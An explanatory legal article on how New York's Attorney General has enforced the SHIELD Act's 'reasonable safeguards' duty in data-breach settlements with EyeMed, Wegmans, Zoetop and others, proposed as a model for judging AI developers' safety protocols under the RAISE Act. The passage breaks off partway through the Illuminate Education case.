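# New York's SHIELD Act "reasonable safeguards" standard as a model for judging AI safety protocols

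## The SHIELD Act's duty and how New York enforces it

New York's 2019 SHIELD Act (Stop Hacks and Improve Electronic Data Security Act) requires companies that hold certain sensitive information about New York residents to protect it with "reasonable safeguards". The legislature left the word "reasonable" largely open, and the state Attorney General, who enforces the Act, has defined it case by case, mostly through written settlements with companies that had suffered a breach. Could the same method be used to judge how AI companies test their models and guard against misuse? The question will soon matter in practice because New York's own law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and contains no general duty of reasonable safety. It does let the Attorney General penalise false statements and breaches of a developer's own safety plan, among other things.

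The companies in question are large frontier developers, which the RAISE Act defines as developers of a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Each must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which documents its protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident of a listed kind, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to over $1 billion in property damage. A mitigation is any measure that lowers a risk found by testing, such as a misuse filter or limits on who gets access.

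### The law before 2019

The Attorney General was settling data-breach cases well before the SHIELD Act, and one of them, against the online glasses and contact lens seller EZcontactsUSA.com, shows what the office lacked. According to the law firm King & Spalding, an intruder got into the website on August 7, 2014, and the company didn't notice until June 5, 2015, when fraudulent charges began appearing on customers' credit cards. The company removed the malware that a forensic analysis found, but it didn't tell customers or law enforcement about the breach, which had potentially exposed more than 25,000 card numbers. The site advertised itself as "100% safe and secure", but the analysis also found no written security policy, no effective firewall configuration, no antivirus software, no monitoring of the website and no testing for vulnerabilities.

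No general New York statute then required an online shop to keep reasonable security, so Attorney General Eric Schneiderman's office based its 2016 settlement with EZcontactsUSA on other laws. Section 899-aa of the General Business Law required companies to notify residents of a breach without unreasonable delay, and EZcontactsUSA had never notified anyone. Sections 349 and 350 prohibited deceptive practices and false advertising, which covered the company's boast. The office also used section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent fraud and illegality in business. The company paid $100,000 and agreed to train its staff, repair the remaining vulnerabilities and maintain reasonable security policies.

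The missing firewall and antivirus software therefore mattered mainly as evidence that the advertisement was false. If a shop with the same security gaps had made no claims about its security and had sent its breach notices on time, the office would have had very little basis for a case under those laws.

The office asked the legislature to close that gap. Companies "would have a legal responsibility" to adopt reasonable safeguards under the bill, according to *A.G. Underwood Announces Broad Support For Shield Act*, an announcement from Schneiderman's successor. Governor Andrew Cuomo signed the bill on July 25, 2019, the law firm Akin Gump noted in *New York Enacts SHIELD Act*. Another firm, Proskauer, wrote that the breach notice rules took effect that October and the security duty on March 21, 2020.

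LegiScan's *Relates to notification of a security breach* (2019), an amended print of the bill, shows how it changed New York's existing notification law. The bill expanded the definition of "breach" from unauthorized acquisition of data to include unauthorized access. It added fingerprints and other biometric data to the protected categories, along with email addresses combined with their passwords. It also removed the condition that a company do business in New York. The security duty, in section 899-bb, was entirely new.

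### What section 899-bb requires

The SHIELD Act requires anyone who owns or licenses computerized data that includes a New York resident's private information to "develop, implement and maintain reasonable safeguards" to protect that information, including when disposing of the data. The quoted wording is from the New York State Senate's *Data security protections*. Public.Law's copy, verified in July 2026, shows no amendment since March 2020.

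The legislature then described two ways for a company to count as compliant. One is for companies already subject to another data security regime: the federal rules for financial institutions under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal health privacy rules (HIPAA), the cybersecurity regulation of the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS), or any other data security rules of a federal or New York agency. Such a company must be "subject to, and in compliance with" the other regime, so a hospital that violates HIPAA gets no protection from this provision.

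Everyone else can qualify by running a data security program with reasonable administrative, technical and physical safeguards. For each of the three kinds the statute has a list of examples:

- Administrative, with six examples: put an employee in charge of the program; identify reasonably foreseeable risks inside and outside the company; assess whether the existing safeguards are enough for those risks; train and manage staff; choose vendors that can protect the data, and bind them to do so by contract; adjust the program as the business or its circumstances change.
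- Technical, with four: assess risks in the design of networks and software; assess risks in processing, sending and storing information; detect, prevent and respond to attacks and failures; regularly test and monitor the controls that matter most.
- Physical, with four: assess the risks of storage and disposal; detect, prevent and respond to intrusions; keep unauthorized people away from private information from collection through to destruction; erase it, beyond reconstruction, within a reasonable time after the business stops needing it.

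A program needs all three kinds of safeguard, but the words "such as" before each list make the fourteen items examples rather than requirements. A company that skips one of them can still argue that its program is reasonable without it, while a company that has done something under all fourteen headings must still have done it reasonably. A company therefore can't be certain in advance that its program complies. The test is rather circular, because a company proves that it has reasonable safeguards by showing that it has reasonable safeguards of three kinds.

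Section 899-bb sets no password length or period for keeping logs, and it mentions neither encryption nor multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password). Five of its fourteen example safeguards are assessments, either of risks or of whether the safeguards are good enough for those risks. Brodsky and Lynn (2026) observe in *Data Breach Liability in New York*, published in the *New York Law Journal*, that the statute does not precisely define "reasonable." Lawyers Alliance's *SHIELD Act Legal Alert*, which advises nonprofits, says reasonableness depends on the facts and circumstances and refers readers to the Attorney General's guidance.

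The office added to that guidance in April 2023 with a data security guide covering authentication, encryption, vendors and data governance. Gesser, Liebermann and colleagues point out in *The New York Attorney General Issues Guidance on Data Security Best Practices* that the guide's recommendations are only advisory, though the office illustrated them with its own SHIELD Act cases. So the technical content of the standard comes from the enforcer. Little in the statute's basic method (find the foreseeable risks, check the safeguards against them, test, adjust) is specific to data, which is the main reason to think the method might also work for AI.

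Small businesses face a less demanding standard. A business counts as small if it meets any one of three tests: fewer than fifty employees, less than $3 million in gross annual revenue in each of the last three fiscal years, or less than $5 million in total assets at year's end. Its safeguards need only be appropriate to its size and complexity, the nature and scope of its activities, and the sensitivity of the personal information it collects. The office has also applied these three factors beyond small businesses, writing them into its settlement with EyeMed, a vision-benefits company whose breach exposed the information of about 2.1 million people.

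Only the Attorney General can sue under section 899-bb. A customer whose Social Security number leaks may still sue for negligence and cite the violation as evidence that the company fell below the standard of care, but according to Brodsky and Lynn, the violation does not create civil liability by itself.

### What a violation costs

The section has no penalty of its own and instead treats a company's failure to keep reasonable safeguards as a violation of section 349, the deceptive-practices law that the office used against EZcontactsUSA. Since February 2026, section 349 has also covered unfair and abusive practices. The Attorney General may ask a court for an injunction and for civil penalties under section 350-d. The main change from 2016 is that the office no longer has to show that the company deceived anyone.

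Section 350-d sets a penalty of up to $5,000 "for each violation" (New York State Senate, *Civil penalty*, 2023). Neither section 350-d nor section 899-bb defines what counts as one violation, and the total penalty depends far more on how violations are counted than on the $5,000 maximum.

The maximum penalty for EyeMed varies widely depending on what counts as a violation. Its breach exposed the information of about 98,632 New Yorkers, and the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the company identified four areas in which its practices fell short. The maximum is $5,000 if the whole lapse is one violation, $20,000 if each area is a violation, and a little over $493 million if each affected New Yorker is a violation. EyeMed paid $600,000, or about $6 for each New Yorker affected. The settlement does not break that sum down, so we can't tell from it which unit the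 office had in mind.

The same problem arises in a lawsuit that New York filed in March 2025 against the insurer Allstate and its National General unit. Bloomberg Law's *New York Sues Allstate Over Driver's License Number Breaches* (2025) reported that more than 165,000 New Yorkers were affected. If violations are counted per person, the theoretical maximum penalty is above $825 million.

The legislature was much more definite about penalties for late or missing breach notices. A knowing or reckless violation carries a penalty of $5,000 or up to $20 per failed notification, whichever is greater. The per-notice amount is capped at $250,000, which a company reaches at 12,500 missed notices. The security duty has no such cap. That probably helps the office negotiate settlements, because a company's lawyers cannot rule out the reading that allows a nine-figure penalty, although the office cannot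 be sure that a judge would accept it.

Section 63(12) of the Executive Law also lets the Attorney General go to court, on five days' notice, to seek an injunction, restitution and damages for repeated or persistent illegality. The text reproduced in Justia's *General Duties* (2025) defines "repeated" to include conduct that affects more than one person, which nearly any data breach would do.

### How an inquiry runs

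Enforcement seems to begin most often with the company's own report of a breach. The company must notify affected New Yorkers, generally within 30 days of discovering the breach. It must also send the Attorney General, the Department of State and the state police a copy of that notice and the approximate number of people affected. In 2022, companies reported 1,876 incidents involving Social Security numbers, which affected more than 3.2 million New Yorkers, according to figures from the Attorney General's office reported by Westfair Online.

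Inquiries can start in other ways. At a 2024 event summarized in Kelley Drye's *What We Learned from … New York*, Jane Azia, then chief of the office's consumer protection bureau, mentioned consumer complaints, market trends, issues raised in the media or by experts, and the staff's own experiences as customers. The Bureau of Internet & Technology, not Azia's bureau, handled the EyeMed breach, but the two bureaus sit in one division and rely on many of the same statutes.

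The Attorney General next demands evidence. Section 349 and section 63(12) both authorize the office to take proof, determine the facts and issue subpoenas before filing suit. A company may ask a court to quash a subpoena, but Azia described a general presumption that the office's subpoenas are proper and warned that objecting may be difficult.

How far the technical review then goes is clearest in the New York Attorney General's *Personal Touch Holding Corp., court filing*, a settlement with a home health company. In January 2021 a Personal Touch employee opened a malicious Excel file attached to a phishing email. A week later the attacker copied 4,383 files out of the network and encrypted 35 servers for ransom. The company notified 316,845 New Yorkers. The office reconstructed all this, but it spent as much effort on what the company had known beforehand:

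- In September 2018 a security firm hired to probe the company's systems from outside had rated the lack of multi-factor authentication a high risk.
- Risk assessments by the company's own employees in 2018 and 2019 had missed that problem and nearly all the others.
- From early 2020 its network contractor had been recommending better detection tools, central logging and a proper risk analysis.
- In March 2020 an outside assessor had found five high-risk gaps and fourteen moderate ones.

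Ten months before the attack, the company's own advisers had told it, in nearly the statute's terms, which risks were foreseeable and which safeguards were insufficient. An investigator who has those documents therefore does not need to define ideal security.

The inquiry also widened in May 2022, when a former employee searched for their own name on Google and found a public spreadsheet of staff Social Security numbers that a benefits-software vendor had left exposed. Personal Touch reported this to the office, which looked into the company's contracts and found no data security agreement with the vendor. The settlement included sixteen findings under HIPAA as well as a finding that Personal Touch had violated section 899-bb. Given the HIPAA findings, the company could hardly have claimed that it satisfied the SHIELD Act by complying with another regime.

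Before suing, the office must write to the company. Section 350-c, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Notice of proposed action* (2026), requires notice by certified mail and a chance to argue, orally or in writing, against a penalty action. Section 349 has a similar step with a deadline of five business days, but the Attorney General can skip this step when seeking urgent relief, according to the New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025). Most companies probably know of the matter before they receive the notice. Azia said that the office hopes for a settlement while preparing for litigation, and that a settlement is usually either a consent order or an assurance of discontinuance, depending on the severity and type of misconduct.

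The assurance of discontinuance is the form that matters most here. Section 63(15) of the Executive Law lets the Attorney General accept a written promise to stop an unlawful practice instead of suing. EyeMed's assurance has a typical structure. It begins with the Attorney General's numbered findings about what happened and which laws the company broke, which the company "neither admits nor denies." EyeMed then promises a written security program, specific controls and an annual review. It had 45 days to pay and 60 days to submit a certification of compliance signed by an officer, with further certifications every year for three years. The closing terms state that the document is not an admission of wrongdoing and that there was no trial or ruling on any fact. Gibson Dunn's *New York Attorney General Enforcement and Policy Update* (2026) found much the same promises across the office's 2025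 data security cases: comprehensive programs, risk assessments, monitoring, encryption and staff training.

Payments in these agreements are sometimes conditional. The retailer Filters Fast agreed to pay $200,000, but half of that was a suspended penalty. Orrick (2021) reported that the company would owe that half only if it was found to have "materially misstated its financial condition".

If a company breaks its assurance, section 63(15) makes evidence of the breach prima facie proof that the company violated the underlying law, and that proof stands unless the company rebuts it. EyeMed also agreed that if the office voided the assurance because EyeMed had misled it, any time limit for suing would count as paused from the day the assurance took effect.

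When the two sides cannot agree, the office goes to court, as it did against National General. The 60-page complaint described a quotation website from which hackers could easily take driver's license numbers, according to *N.Y. AG files complaint in Allstate data breach* (Bailey, 2025). The defendants moved the case to federal court, arguing that it raised questions about federal data security law. On October 28, 2025, Judge Lewis Kaplan sent it back to state court. Part of his reasoning, reported in *New York State (Court) Of Mind* (Maatman, Garippo and Underwood, 2025), bears directly on section 899-bb. He wrote that whether a company's compliance with federal rules protects it from liability under the state statutes is an "inherently fact-intensive" question, and that an answer in this case would probably give little guidance in later ones.

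## EyeMed, Wegmans and SHEIN: how safeguards were found wanting

In 2022 the Attorney General settled three data-breach cases and explained, finding by finding, why each company's security was not good enough. EyeMed protected an email account poorly. Wegmans, a supermarket chain, left customer files open to the public. Zoetop, the owner of the fashion sites SHEIN and ROMWE, lost tens of millions of passwords and then misled its customers about the loss. Each finding is only a few sentences long, so the reasoning needs some explanation.

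### EyeMed's enrollment mailbox

Some of EyeMed's clients used one of its email accounts to send in changes to people's vision coverage. On June 24, 2020, three months after the SHIELD Act's security duty took effect, an intruder logged in to that account with a working username and password. For a week the intruder could read emails and attachments dating back to January 3, 2014, which included Social Security numbers, birth certificates and medical diagnoses. EyeMed noticed on July 1, when the intruder used the account to send about 2,000 phishing emails disguised as a request for proposal, and clients asked about them. Its staff blocked the intruder the same day. A forensic firm later confirmed that the intruder could have copied the mailbox's contents but couldn't tell whether that had happened.

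In the January 2022 settlement, the New York Attorney General concluded that EyeMed had violated section 899-bb, section 349 and section 63(12). The office also quoted EyeMed's privacy policy, which promised "generally accepted industry standards", so the deception theory from the EZcontactsUSA case was still in use alongside the new duty. It found four failings:

- Authentication: anyone with the password could open the mailbox from a web browser, because EyeMed had not turned on multi-factor authentication (MFA) for it. The office considered this inadequate for an account with so much sensitive information in it. It added that EyeMed knew how much MFA mattered, having required it for years on its VPN, the encrypted connection through which staff reach a company network from outside.
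- Passwords: EyeMed set a minimum of eight characters and allowed six wrong guesses before locking the account. The office again pointed to EyeMed's own practice, since administrator accounts needed at least twelve characters.
- Logging: EyeMed's Microsoft license kept logs for no more than 90 days and did not show which emails a user had opened or what the user had searched for. The forensic firm therefore couldn't work out what the intruder had seen.
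- Retention: the office called it unreasonable to leave personal information in the mailbox for up to six years instead of copying it to a more secure system and deleting the old emails. The poor protection of the account, it added, made this worse.

The retention finding shows that the office judged the safeguards together. It might have tolerated six years of emails behind a strong login, or a weak login on a nearly empty mailbox.

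Besides paying the $600,000, EyeMed agreed to remedies that mostly match the findings. It must use MFA on all administrative and remote-access accounts, keep network logs for at least a year, and delete personal information once it has no business or legal reason to keep it. The office also required EyeMed to encrypt private information, run regular penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in), and forbid shared accounts, though it had not criticized the company on these points.

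### EyeMed's stricter rules elsewhere

Because EyeMed already used MFA on its VPN, the office needed less evidence about cost, expert advice and the practices of similar companies to show that MFA was a reasonable thing to expect in 2020. The company could hardly argue that a technology its staff already used was exotic or unaffordable. An AI developer that guards one model more strictly than another could face the same comparison.

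The argument that the mailbox needed as much protection as the VPN depends on facts about the mailbox, because the comparison can't show it. The mailbox was reachable from any browser and held information on 2.1 million people.

The password comparison is weaker. Administrators can change other people's accounts, so a risk-based program should require stronger passwords from them. The twelve-character rule therefore counts against EyeMed only if a breach of the mailbox could do about as much harm as a breach of an administrator account. Perhaps it could, since the mailbox held six years of Social Security numbers, but the office asserted this with little argument.

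It's also doubtful that a longer password would have helped. EyeMed believed the intruder had probably phished the password, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order*, although investigators never established this. If an employee types a password into a fake login page, the thief gets it whether it has eight characters or twelve. So the office faulted EyeMed's password rules without showing that they had let the intruder in. MFA, by contrast, would probably have stopped a thief who had only the password.

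The law blog Data Protection Report objected more broadly to the office's treatment of EyeMed's partial measures as evidence against it. The blog called this a "potentially dangerous precedent" that could discourage companies from improving security where they can't do it everywhere at once. EyeMed is a fairly sympathetic example because it had begun rolling out MFA to its email accounts when the intruder got in, but hadn't yet reached the compromised account.

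EyeMed would probably not have been better off with no MFA at all. Without the sentence about the VPN, the mailbox's exposure and contents would still support the finding. The office can also show in other ways that a company knew of a risk. In the Personal Touch case, it used a security firm's warning about missing MFA. Most inquiries begin with a breach, so a company that protects half its accounts has at least reduced the chance of an inquiry.

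The objection is stronger on the order and pace of a rollout. While a company is introducing MFA across thousands of accounts, some won't have it yet. If every such gap proves fault, only a company that switches MFA on everywhere at once can avoid blame. A fair test would be whether EyeMed protected the riskiest accounts first and moved quickly. The Attorney General's findings address neither point.

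DFS's findings help with the second. EyeMed moved its email to Microsoft Office 365 in December 2018 but did not start rolling out MFA there until March 2020. It finished about six months later, on September 18. At that pace, if EyeMed had started when it moved its email, it would have finished by the middle of 2019, a year before the attack. The objection is therefore a fair criticism of how the office wrote its finding, but it does little to excuse EyeMed's delay.

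The office also recorded in footnotes that, after the attack, EyeMed finished its MFA rollout, reduced the number of login attempts allowed and bought a license with better logs. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff prove negligence with evidence of repairs made after an accident, partly because that would discourage repairs. Such evidence can sometimes be used to show that a precaution was feasible. The office did not explain whether it listed EyeMed's fixes as evidence against the company or to give it credit for making them.

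### The same mailbox under DFS's rules

DFS could examine the same breach because EyeMed holds a New York license to sell insurance. In October 2022, DFS imposed a $4.5 million penalty, seven and a half times what the Attorney General had obtained, and barred EyeMed from recovering the money through insurance or a tax deduction.

DFS's cybersecurity regulation is much more specific than section 899-bb. Since March 1, 2018, it has required MFA for anyone who connects to a company's internal network from outside, unless the company's chief information security officer has approved an equivalent or better control in writing. DFS therefore had to establish only that EyeMed had not turned on MFA for the mailbox and that its security officer had not approved an alternative. It did not need to draw a comparison with the VPN or argue about how sensitive the emails were.

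The regulation also requires a periodic risk assessment, on which a company must base its security program and its written policy. EyeMed had hired outside vendors to audit its IT controls and review its business risks. DFS found that this work did not meet the rule and that none of it had considered the personal information in the mailbox. More than two years after the breach, EyeMed still had no compliant assessment. This one gap led to three violations, one each for the assessment, the program and the policy.

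DFS also found that nine employees had shared one username and password for the mailbox, and that EyeMed had no process for disposing of the old data in it. The regulation requires companies to certify their compliance each year. EyeMed did so for 2017 through 2020, in good faith by its own account, but DFS found all four certifications improper. EyeMed filed the first on February 15, 2018, two weeks before the MFA rule took effect, so the missing MFA can't have made it improper. DFS must have based that finding on one of the other failings, but the order does not specify which.

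Not all of this depended on having a specific rule. Section 899-bb also mentions identifying foreseeable risks and managing employees, so the Attorney General could have made findings about the risk assessment and the shared login. The settlement's ban on shared accounts suggests that the office may have known about the sharing. But DFS did need its own rules to date EyeMed's noncompliance to long before any intruder arrived without deciding when the lack of MFA had become unreasonable. It also needed them for the findings about certifications. The SHIELD Act does not require companies to certify anything in advance, so the Attorney General had only the privacy policy to compare with the facts.

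The Attorney General applied the open standard to one failing that DFS's order left out, treating the limits of the logs as a violation.

EyeMed's certifications might also have complicated the Attorney General's case if it had gone to court. DFS had not yet rejected the four certifications when EyeMed settled with the Attorney General in January 2022, so EyeMed could have offered them as evidence that it complied with DFS's regulation and therefore with the SHIELD Act. The Attorney General would then have had to prove that EyeMed had broken another agency's rules. The Attorney General's findings do not discuss this possibility.

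### The multistate settlement

New Jersey, Oregon and Florida led a third investigation of the mailbox, and Pennsylvania joined them. It ended in May 2023 with a $2.5 million payment (New Jersey Attorney General, 2023). The four states relied on their own consumer protection and data security laws and on HIPAA, which state attorneys general may enforce.

The New Jersey Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2023) states that EyeMed's internal policy prohibited this kind of login sharing, which DFS's order does not mention. Nine employees shared the login anyway. This is better evidence than the VPN comparison, because a company that uses MFA on its VPN may still have sensible reasons for not yet using it on email. The objection about punishing partial improvement does not apply here, since EyeMed only needed to follow its existing rule.

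The states also found that EyeMed's outside risk assessments had not covered the email system, and they treated this omission as a breach of HIPAA's requirement for an accurate and thorough assessment. They alleged six HIPAA violations in all. They also treated the failures to secure the account and to delete old information as each being a separate unfair or deceptive practice. EyeMed did not admit to any of the findings or alleged violations.

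| | New York Attorney General, January 2022 | DFS, October 2022 | Four other states, May 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | $600,000 | $4.5 million | $2.5 million |
| No MFA on the mailbox | Unreasonable, given its contents and the VPN | Breach of a rule in force since March 2018 | Failure to verify users' identity under HIPAA |
| Shared login | No finding | Breach of the rule on user access | Breach of HIPAA, and against EyeMed's own policy |
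| Risk assessment | No finding | None that complied | Left out email |
| Limited logs | Inadequate | No finding | Noted, but no separate violation |
| Old emails | Unreasonable to keep there | No disposal process | Unfair or deceptive practice |
| Yearly certifications | None required | Four improper | None required |
| Checks afterwards | Certificate signed by an officer, yearly | Risk assessment and a plan for DFS to approve | Four outside assessments, then certificates |

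The outside assessments are the main improvement on New York's terms. An independent assessor had to check EyeMed's compliance with each requirement of the settlement within 120 days and then once a year for three years. The assessor had to assign at least one person with a recognised security or auditing qualification and five years' experience. New York had accepted a certificate signed by an EyeMed officer, and DFS's experience with EyeMed's certifications is a reason to doubt how reliable such a certificate is.

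EyeMed paid a total of $7.6 million in settlements over one mailbox. The settlements don't show how the sums were reached, so they don't support the conclusion that specific rules bring larger penalties. DFS said it considered factors including the gravity of the violations and EyeMed's cooperation, which it praised.

### Wegmans and the open storage containers

On April 5, 2021, a security researcher warned Wegmans that customer data was publicly accessible, and nobody replied. After the researcher tried again about a week later, the company investigated and found a cloud storage container open to the public, according to Data Protection Report's *More New York SHIELD Act Guidance* (2022). The container had been open since Wegmans set it up in January 2018 and held a database backup with more than three million records of customers' email addresses and passwords. Wegmans then found a second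 open container, dating from November 2018, with names, addresses and values derived from driver's license numbers. The two exposures lasted about 39 and 30 months, according to Insurance Journal's *Grocery Chain Wegmans Settles with New York Over Data Breach* (2022). They affected more than 830,000 New Yorkers.

Wegmans settled in June 2022 for $400,000. The Attorney General relied on the same three laws as in the EyeMed case, as Akin Gump's *Warning for Businesses* (2022) explains. Wegmans had made both configuration mistakes before the SHIELD Act existed, but the Act requires companies to maintain safeguards as well as implement them, and the containers stayed open for more than a year after that duty took effect. The Attorney General's office also found it deceptive that the company's privacy policy described data security as a "top priority" and claimed "administrative, technical and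 physical safeguards", which are the Act's three categories.

The office faulted Wegmans in five areas. The first, access controls, was a clear failure because Wegmans had left a file of customer passwords open to the public. The finding on asset management better explains why the mistake lasted so long. Wegmans kept no inventory of the cloud assets that contained personal information and ran no security assessments of its cloud databases. Without knowing where its data was stored, the company couldn't identify the risks to it.

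The password finding concerns SHA-1, an outdated hashing algorithm from the 1990s that Wegmans had used on over 1.8 million passwords in the exposed backup. A website that hashes passwords runs each one through a mathematical function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and stores only the result. A thief who takes the stored results has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. SHA-1 is so fast that a thief can test enormous numbers of guesses. Wegmans replaced it with PBKDF2, which repeats the calculation many times to slow guessing down.

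Wegmans had recognised the problem itself and started moving to PBKDF2 in 2016. But a site can compute a new hash of a password only when it has the password, which normally means when the customer logs in, so customers who stayed away kept the old hash. The office reasonably did not accept this as an excuse. Wegmans could have made inactive customers choose new passwords, or it could have run the stored SHA-1 hashes through PBKDF2, which needs no login. Unlike EyeMed's MFA rollout, which was going to reach every mailbox eventually, Wegmans' method would never reach a customer who didn't come back.

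Wegmans stopped storing passwords with SHA-1 in January 2020, two months before the security duty took effect. After March 2020, only the old backup remained, and it was still open to the public. The finding therefore makes most sense if it concerns old copies of data, which a company is still responsible for after modernising its live system.

The office also faulted Wegmans for retaining checksums of driver's license numbers, which are short values computed from the numbers. Wegmans had no reasonable business purpose for keeping license information indefinitely. The office rejected the idea that the conversion made the data harmless, since checksums "are not immune from attack". There are few enough possible license numbers that a computer can calculate checksums for a great many of them and look for matches. Data Protection Report concluded that even good hashing may not help a company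 that had no reason to hold the data.

### Liability without proven theft

Akin Gump wrote that there was no evidence that anyone had misused the Wegmans data or that any "bad actor" had accessed it. Wegmans also said there was no evidence of misuse. It disagreed with some of the Attorney General's conclusions but did not identify them in the statement that Insurance Journal quoted.

This lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because Wegmans kept its cloud logs for only 30 days. When it began to investigate, the logs covered about one month of a 39-month exposure. In a statement reported by Greenwood in *Wegmans hit with $400,000 data-breach penalty* (2022), the office similarly complained that security incidents were hard to investigate without long-term logs.

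If liability depended on proof of theft, companies would have a reason to keep fewer logs. That is probably the best practical argument for the office's approach. The text of section 899-bb also supports it, because it requires companies to maintain reasonable safeguards, and a company can fail to do that whether or not anyone steals data. Akin Gump contrasts this with private class actions in federal court, where customers must show concrete harm before they can sue, a requirement the Supreme Court reinforced in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*.

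The Wegmans case goes further than EyeMed. EyeMed had an intruder, though investigators couldn't prove that the intruder had copied anything. At Wegmans, the only outsider known to have found the data was the researcher who reported it. But private data had still been open to the public for more than three years, so the case does not show that the office would penalise a company whose weak safeguards had not yet exposed anything. Since Wegmans settled, no court has tested the theory.

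The amount of harm may still have affected how much each company paid. Wegmans paid about 48 cents for each affected New Yorker, while EyeMed paid about $6. But EyeMed exposed Social Security numbers and diagnoses, and Wegmans exposed mostly contact details and hashed passwords, so the difference may reflect the kind of data as much as the lack of a known thief in the Wegmans case.

Wegmans agreed to keep a detailed inventory of its cloud assets, test its cloud security every year, and store logs for a year, with at least 90 days' worth readily accessible. It had 90 days to delete private information that it had no business reason to keep, and 240 days for other personal information. An outside assessor must review its program, with further reviews each year for three years. Wegmans must also give security researchers a clearly advertised way to report problems. This requirement apparently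 responds to the unanswered warning of April 5, which none of the five findings covers.

### Zoetop and the 2018 breach

Attackers got into Zoetop's network in June 2018, and the company found out from its payment processor. A bank had noticed that several customers with fraudulent charges had all shopped at SHEIN. A cybersecurity firm then found that the attackers had altered the code that handled purchases to try to capture card details. They had also stolen the login credentials of 39 million SHEIN accounts, 375,000 of which belonged to New Yorkers, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *New York Attorney General Fines E-Commerce Parent Company for Failing to Properly* (2022).

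Zoetop agreed in October 2022 to pay $1.9 million. As in the Wegmans case, the office criticised an outdated way of protecting passwords. Zoetop's hashing algorithm was already known to be insecure, and the company added only a two-digit "salt", as Johnston, Falcon and Johnson explain in *Here Comes the Fashion (Cybersecurity) Police*. A salt is a random string that a site adds to each password before hashing it, so that a thief has to attack each password separately. Two digits allow only 100 salts, so a thief could hash each guess 100 times, once with each salt, and compare the results with all 39 million accounts.

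Wegmans showed that it understood the weakness of its old hashing algorithm when it moved to a better one. The published accounts of the Zoetop findings mention no such step, and the criticism rests on what security specialists generally knew. This reasoning demands more of companies, because they cannot defend themselves by saying they did not know. It also works only where specialists broadly agree that a technique is obsolete, as they did about these hashing methods.

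The weakness probably did damage. In June 2020, login details for ROMWE customers appeared on the dark web in plain text, and investigators concluded that they had likely come from the 2018 attack. If Zoetop had hashed those passwords, someone had recovered them. More than 7 million ROMWE accounts were involved, about 500,000 of them in New York.

Other findings concerned card data and monitoring. Because of a configuration mistake, Zoetop's system wrote unencrypted card data to a debugging log whenever certain transactions failed. The company also allegedly didn't know where on its systems it stored card information (Appel, 2022), a problem similar to Wegmans' missing inventory. Zoetop did not regularly check its logs or test its network for vulnerabilities, and it had no comprehensive incident response plan.

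Several of these failings violated the payment card industry's private security standard, and an investigator qualified under that standard identified them after the breach. The Attorney General could therefore use both a detailed standard and an expert's findings. Copeland and Milmoe (2022) write in *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* that Zoetop had not given the investigator enough access for a thorough inquiry, so the findings covered only part of the system. Zoetop was certified under the standard in April 2019, after the attack.

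Zoetop also made false statements about the breach. Of the affected accounts, 6.42 million had placed an order, and Zoetop advised the holders of those in the United States, Canada and Europe to change their passwords. It publicly told customers that only 6.42 million people were affected and that it was notifying all of them, but it left more than 32.5 million account holders uninformed, including 255,294 New Yorkers, according to The Fashion Law. It also claimed to have seen no evidence that anyone had taken card information from its systems, although it had received reports that this might have happened.

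Zoetop was hardly more open about ROMWE. When it first reset passwords in 2020, it told customers that they had not updated their password in more than 365 days and did not mention a breach. It did not tell them about the breach until December 30, 2020, about six months after it found the credentials.

The legal basis is less clear than in the other two cases. The attack came about 21 months before the SHIELD Act's security duty took effect, so section 899-bb can't have applied to Zoetop's safeguards at the time. State AG Report's *AG James Secures $1.9 Million Settlement with Online Retailer For Security Breach* cites only "New York consumer protection laws", without section numbers. Section 349 and section 63(12) are the most likely candidates, since the Attorney General's office had used them against EZcontactsUSA. The late notice to ROMWE customers may also have raised an issue under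 the breach notification law, section 899-aa.

The case is therefore weak evidence of what section 899-bb requires, although the office described Zoetop's security measures as unreasonable. It is more useful as a lesson about honesty after a breach. The Zoetop and Wegmans breaches each affected a little over 800,000 New Yorkers, but Zoetop paid nearly five times as much. Wegmans had not lied about its breach, but it also had no proven theft, so the two cases don't show how much of the difference was due to Zoetop's lies.

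In *New York AG's SHEIN Haul*, David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, told The Record that actions like this one could encourage companies to improve their security. The $1.9 million payment alone can't have been much of an incentive for SHEIN, since The Fashion Law estimated the brand's 2021 sales at $16 billion or more, or roughly $1.9 million an hour. The continuing obligations are more substantial. Zoetop must use robust password hashing, monitor and scan its network, reset passwords promptly after a breach, and give the Attorney General copies of outside security assessments for five years.

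## Education and health cases of 2025 and 2026

The Attorney General's latest data security settlements concern school and medical records. Illuminate Education, whose software helps schools track attendance and grades, settled in November 2025. The pediatric practice network Boston Children's Health Physicians (BCHP) and its IT contractor, XTIUM, settled in October 2026. The Perry Johnson group, five related medical transcription and coding companies, settled the following month. The office relied less on comparisons like the one with EyeMed's VPN in the Illuminate and BCHP cases, and more on what outside experts had told the companies before their breaches.

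### Illuminate and a former employee's key

In late December 2021, attackers tried five stolen access keys on Illuminate's systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud platform where the company kept student data. An access key works like a username and password for software. The fifth key belonged to an employee who had left years earlier. Nobody had cancelled it, and it gave access to the systems behind one of Illuminate's product lines. From December 28 to January 8, the attackers copied hundreds of unencrypted database backups, which included students' names, birth dates, disability information and disciplinary records.

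An Amazon threat-detection tool registered 44 suspicious events in that part of the system between December 27 and January 2. Illuminate didn't review them, and its staff learned only after the attack that the tool had been running there. All 44 events appeared to come from the attackers, so false alarms don't seem to explain why they were missed. When the attackers began deleting files on January 8, staff noticed and shut them out within hours. Reviewing the alerts earlier could well have cut the theft short.

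Illuminate first counted 1.1 million affected current and former New York students. In 2023, under new owners, it found that the analysis had been incomplete and raised the figure to 1.7 million, at about 750 schools.

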